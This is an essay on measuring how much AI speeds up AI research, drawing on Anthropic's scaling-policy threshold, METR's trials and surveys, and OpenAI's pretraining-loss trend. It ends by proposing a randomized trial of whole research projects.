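A doubling matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that a model could cross this threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for instance by doubling it. Speedups from hiring more people or buying more compute do not count.

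In that document, published in April, Anthropic reported that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress, partly because the people responsible for the gains said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

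Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about fourfold, and Anthropic also estimated that doubling progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times that, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this. With an exponent of 0.55, a true researcher speedup of 40 would make progress 5.4 times as fast, and the exponent would have to be about 0.25 for progress only to double. Anthropic may have meant only that staff exaggerated in its survey, but outsiders can't tell because its method isn't public.

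The threshold changed in July. Anthropic now compares its progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice that rate and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

Anthropic's public August risk report estimated that AI sped up the company's research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. That version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

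Anthropic's latest position is that it has not crossed the threshold, but it said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Anthropic's November models still did not declare the threshold crossed, and objects to that decision. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Both rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the benchmark index as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence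 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

These figures allow another check, from AI progress back to researcher speedup. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast, and Greenblatt's formula then implies a researcher speedup of about 3.8. That is higher than Kwa's 2.5, but it applies to a date several months later. This conversion also widens the errors that the forward conversion narrowed. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which would imply a researcher speedup of about 1.7 or 9.

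The result also depends on how much compute the researchers had. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did so, a researcher speedup of 2.35 would be enough to explain the whole acceleration of 1.9. AI alone would then make progress only 1.4 times as fast, which would put its share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the incentive, so the argument needs data on how much compute Anthropic's researchers actually received. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of its own allocation.

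## Measuring a workflow after it has been rebuilt

Lines of code and benchmark trends give a rough check on an estimate, but neither compares the old workflow with the new one. To compare the two, an estimator can run an experiment, ask people who have used both, or track a result that both are meant to produce. Once the list of tasks has changed, each method captures only some of the changes.

| Method | Removed steps | Different projects | Cause of the gain |
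|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning single tasks to AI or no AI | Only those inside a task | Misses them | Clear, for those tasks |
| Asking how much longer current work would take without AI | Only if people remember them | Counts them at their full old time cost | Rests on people's judgement |
| Asking how much more valuable the work is | Only if people remember them | Counts them at their value | Rests on people's judgement |
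| Tracking a final result, such as model quality | Includes them all | Includes them all | Unknown |
| Assigning whole projects to an old or a rebuilt process | Includes them | Only if teams may choose projects | Clear |

### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5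 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools.

The design still matters because later trials copied it. Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so wordier code or smaller pull requests could not make AI look better. But defining tasks in advance also kept most kinds of redesign out of the trial, which covered only programming and required developers to split up anything that would take more than two hours. In the invented project, the 16 hours of coding would become at least eight tasks, and most of the other 24 hours would not be in the trial.

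The tasks also don't quite match the list that defines uplift on old tasks or the list that defines uplift on new tasks. Someone who expects to do half of the tasks without AI will probably choose some from each list. METR thinks this made little difference in early 2025, when developers didn't seem to change their tasks because of AI.

The trial did detect new steps inside a task. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Few studies have measured these steps directly instead of asking people to remember them.

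### The tasks developers withheld

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

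METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers less willing to take part.

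Withholding a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a speedup of 3.04. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured speedup is 1.11. METR points out that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example a fifth of the tasks account for most of the hours worked by hand.

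METR says its estimate is probably a lower bound on the productivity effect. That seems right for the time AI saves on developers' current tasks, but it is less certain for the value of their work. If nobody would have done the two 20-hour tasks before AI, they may be Cadillac tasks, and a speedup of 3.04 would overstate the gain. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks that suit agents.

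Agents also made the time records less reliable. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

Even with full cooperation, a trial that assigns single tasks would miss changes in the process around them, because people in the same organisation do both the tasks with AI and the tasks without it. In the rebuilt version of the invented project, software restarts failed runs, which saves 4 hours whether or not the researcher uses AI. Without AI, the whole project would then take 36 hours instead of the original 40. Dividing 36 by the 26.5 hours the rebuilt process takes with AI gives a speedup of 1.36, but the true speedup, measured from the original 40 hours, is 1.51.

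The measured speedup can also be too high. Suppose the infrastructure team has stopped answering questions because agents now answer them, and a researcher without AI needs 12 hours for problems that used to take 6. The project without AI then takes 42 hours, and the measured speedup is 1.58. Neither comparison includes the process as it was before AI, because the group no longer has it.

### Asking about value and speed

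METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, asked about value as well as speed. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It had three questions about value:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to "deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If the team had to replace the respondent with equally skilled and knowledgeable people who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
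- What fraction of the value of their work would respondents have produced without AI?

The first is close to Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration and the second to parallel labor acceleration. The median answers to the three questions implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On a separate question about speed, people estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. Speed estimates should be higher if people have taken on Cadillac tasks.

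METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up anything else, that person's gain in speed is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, no matter how little the website is worth.

There are several reasons to doubt the answers. Answers to the question about fractions should be roughly the inverse of answers to the question about months, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy. METR also expected larger answers to the question about copies, since several people can't divide up one person's work perfectly, but the answers weren't clearly larger. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have corrected too much.

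METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspects the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

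Unlike a trial of single tasks, the question about months lets respondents count work that the rebuilt process removed, such as the hours they remember spending on requests to the infrastructure team. Recent hires never worked under the old process, so they can only guess. METR also warns that individual gains don't capture changes in how a company is organised, or research that agents do on their own. For example, if a company merges two teams' work and removes a handover, each person may feel only slightly more productive, even though the company finishes projects much sooner.

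METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about their employees' gains, and ask about value instead of speed. Managers are more likely to notice that a handover has disappeared, but they may have chosen the new process and want it to look successful, so their answers need checking too.

### Anthropic's staff poll

The median in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff was higher, at about 4 times, although the question covered only projects they would have worked on "regardless". METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks anyway, including ones they took on because AI made those tasks quick.

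If staff answered as Anthropic asked, 4 is the uplift on old tasks, and the uplift in value should be at least 4. If they answered for their current tasks, 4 is the uplift on new tasks, and the uplift in value is at most 4 and could be much lower.

On the first reading, staff finish their old projects four times faster, which means removing three quarters of the hours those projects used to take. If coding took half of the time before AI, making it instant would only double the speed, so staff would also have to halve the time they spend on everything else. That is possible in a thoroughly rebuilt process, but hard to believe for the typical staff member in March. The second reading fits better with METR's median of 3 for speed, although the two surveys covered different people and Anthropic's staff had a stronger model. Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully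 about the subtleties of the question.

The poll was at least much larger than Anthropic's earlier surveys for its system cards, which had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used one of these surveys in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

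A future poll could make the two readings easier to separate by asking about specific work. For example, it could ask respondents to name the last project they finished before they had coding agents, and to estimate how many hours it would take today, including checking. A second question could ask how long last month's work would have taken under the old process. The answers would give separate estimates of uplift on old tasks and on new tasks. They would still depend on people's memory and judgement, which the early-2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

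### Pretraining loss

Measuring final results doesn't require anybody to remember the old process. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the record of 13 models tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

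This measure includes every kind of redesign that affects pretraining. If OpenAI's researchers stopped holding a meeting, merged three steps, or ran more experiments and were less selective about them, the change counts to the extent that it improved the model. A Cadillac task that didn't improve the model doesn't count. An estimator doesn't need a list of tasks, their time shares or an elasticity.

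For the same reason, the measure can't show how much of the gain came from redesign. More computing power, better data and older ideas that finally worked would all lower the loss too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. This explanation doesn't involve AI help, and gw presents it as the one other explanations have to beat, not as definitely true.

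Suppose a company's researchers find enough improvements each year to lower the loss by 0.06, but for two years they can't get any of them to work in a large model. The loss stays flat for those two years, then falls by 0.18 in the third, when they fix the problem and apply all three years of improvements. The trend suddenly becomes much steeper, although the researchers worked at the same pace throughout.

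Even if AI caused the whole change, the factor of seven would not be a research speedup. Nobody knows how much research it takes to lower the loss by 0.01, and it may take much less just after someone has fixed a long-standing fault. Pretraining is also only part of the work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving problems. If a company moved its best researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, the loss could fall faster without overall progress speeding up.

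Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break in OpenAI's trend to match the one in the loss. An estimator who used either index instead of the loss would therefore find no recent acceleration at OpenAI. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

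Anthropic's acceleration on its benchmark index also has a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued since that year, argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so their acceleration may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later, rather than the result of help from coding agents.

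METR's assessment of Anthropic went further than this, but it required extensive access to the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on compute and staffing. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though they think factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Their estimate of AI's share is still tentative, and it doesn't separate task acceleration from task elimination, so another company can't use it to predict what it would gain from rebuilding its process.

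### A trial of whole projects

A better trial would assign whole projects or teams to either the old process or a rebuilt one, ideally with three groups. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for AI research. If people in the invented project spend 3 hours specifying and 5 hours checking wherever they use agents, the groups would compare as follows.

| Group | Human hours per project | Speedup |
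|---|---|---|
| Old process without AI | 40 | 1 |
| Old process with agents | 36 | 1.11 |
| Rebuilt process with agents | 26.5 | 1.51 |

The middle group separates the effect of the agents from the effect of the redesign. Adding agents to the old process gives a speedup of 1.11, and rebuilding the process around them gives a further speedup of 1.36. If nobody will work without AI, the company can drop the first group and still measure the effect of the redesign, which estimates based on time shares are most likely to miss.

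The organisers would define the required result before assigning the project. For example, they might ask teams to determine whether a new data filter improves a model's score by at least one point over three training runs, and to write up the work so that an outsider can reproduce it. Each team could reach the result in its own way. A step that the rebuilt process doesn't need would take no hours, and nobody would have to decide which task it belonged to.

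Because the trial fixes the result, it can't detect a change in which projects people choose. To measure this, the organisers could give other teams the same budget of time and compute for three months and let them pick their own projects. Experienced researchers who don't know which process each team used would then compare the findings. Such judgements are noisy, so this part would need many comparisons.

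The trial needs three separate records of what each project used:

- **Human hours**, including those of colleagues on other teams who answer questions or review code.
- **Elapsed time**, from the start of the project to the accepted result.
- **Compute**, because a team can save hours by running more experiments and choosing them less carefully.

Combining measures such as human hours and compute into one score would hide trade-offs that a forecaster needs to know about. A process that halves human hours but doubles compute could speed up one company's research and slow down another's.

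Participants would also keep a time diary for a week before the change, a week just after it, and again three and six months later. They would repeat the diary because a removed step can return in another form, for example if people stop watching runs but start watching the agents that watch them. Screen recordings would be more accurate than diaries, but labelling them by hand takes a lot of work.

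Assessing quality requires a follow-up of at least six months. Someone outside the team would repeat a sample of the experiments, and the organisers would add any later repair time to the total for the project that caused it. They should separately report the hours spent building the new process, since a company spends them only once if the process lasts.

### What the trial would cost

The main difficulty is that research projects vary widely in length. Suppose that about two thirds of projects take between half and twice the typical time. A trial would then need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 36 and 26.5 hours at the usual 5% significance level.

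Asking people in advance how long each project should take, and adjusting for their forecasts, would reduce this number. In the early-2025 trial, developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI. Forecasts that good would reduce the number to about 50 projects per group. People probably forecast whole research projects less well than two-hour tasks, so the reduction may be smaller.

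The trial requires a moderate amount of extra work if the company wanted the findings anyway. With two groups of 50 projects, those under the old process would take 475 extra hours in total. If diaries and quality checks took another 5 hours per project, the trial would add about 975 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. This estimate excludes compute, the delay to the slower projects, and the resources needed to keep the old process going, such as an infrastructure team that still answers questions.

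A group working without AI would cost more, judging by METR's survey, in which the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That is about $4,600 for a researcher paid $100 an hour. METR regards these answers as weak evidence and suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' AI access for a month. Choosing those people at random and recording what they produced would also provide a small comparison group.

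If a trial assigns projects instead of teams, the same people may work under both processes. They will then carry habits and tools from one to the other, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole teams reduces this problem, but projects from the same team resemble one another, so the trial needs more projects. Similarly, METR says that assigning developers instead of tasks would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

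A company that plans to rebuild its process anyway could make measurement much less expensive by choosing at random which teams switch first. Every team would eventually switch, and each month the company could compare the teams that had switched with those still waiting. Both groups would have the same models that month, so better models alone wouldn't create a difference. The results might still go out of date soon after the last team switched.

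### The closest published trial

The closest study to this design is a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own active time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

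The pilot set the task but let participants choose the method, so the speedup includes any time they saved by skipping or merging steps. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for withholding tasks in the earlier trial. But the figure of 1.8 compares working with one model to working with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It is also a ratio of active human hours, and elapsed time may have changed by a different factor.

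The task suits AI unusually well because a faster script is easy to recognise. Anthropic uses a similar test, in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that its models' average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Projects that depend more on judgement will probably show smaller differences between models.

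A follow-up could test redesign in the same way, by giving every participant the same model and varying the process instead. One group would have to request cluster access and get a colleague's approval for each run, while the other would have agents that launch runs and a single check at the end. Eight hours from each of 20 participants would cost $16,000 at $100 an hour. A trial that small could detect only a large difference, but it would show whether the measurements work before a company tried them on whole projects.
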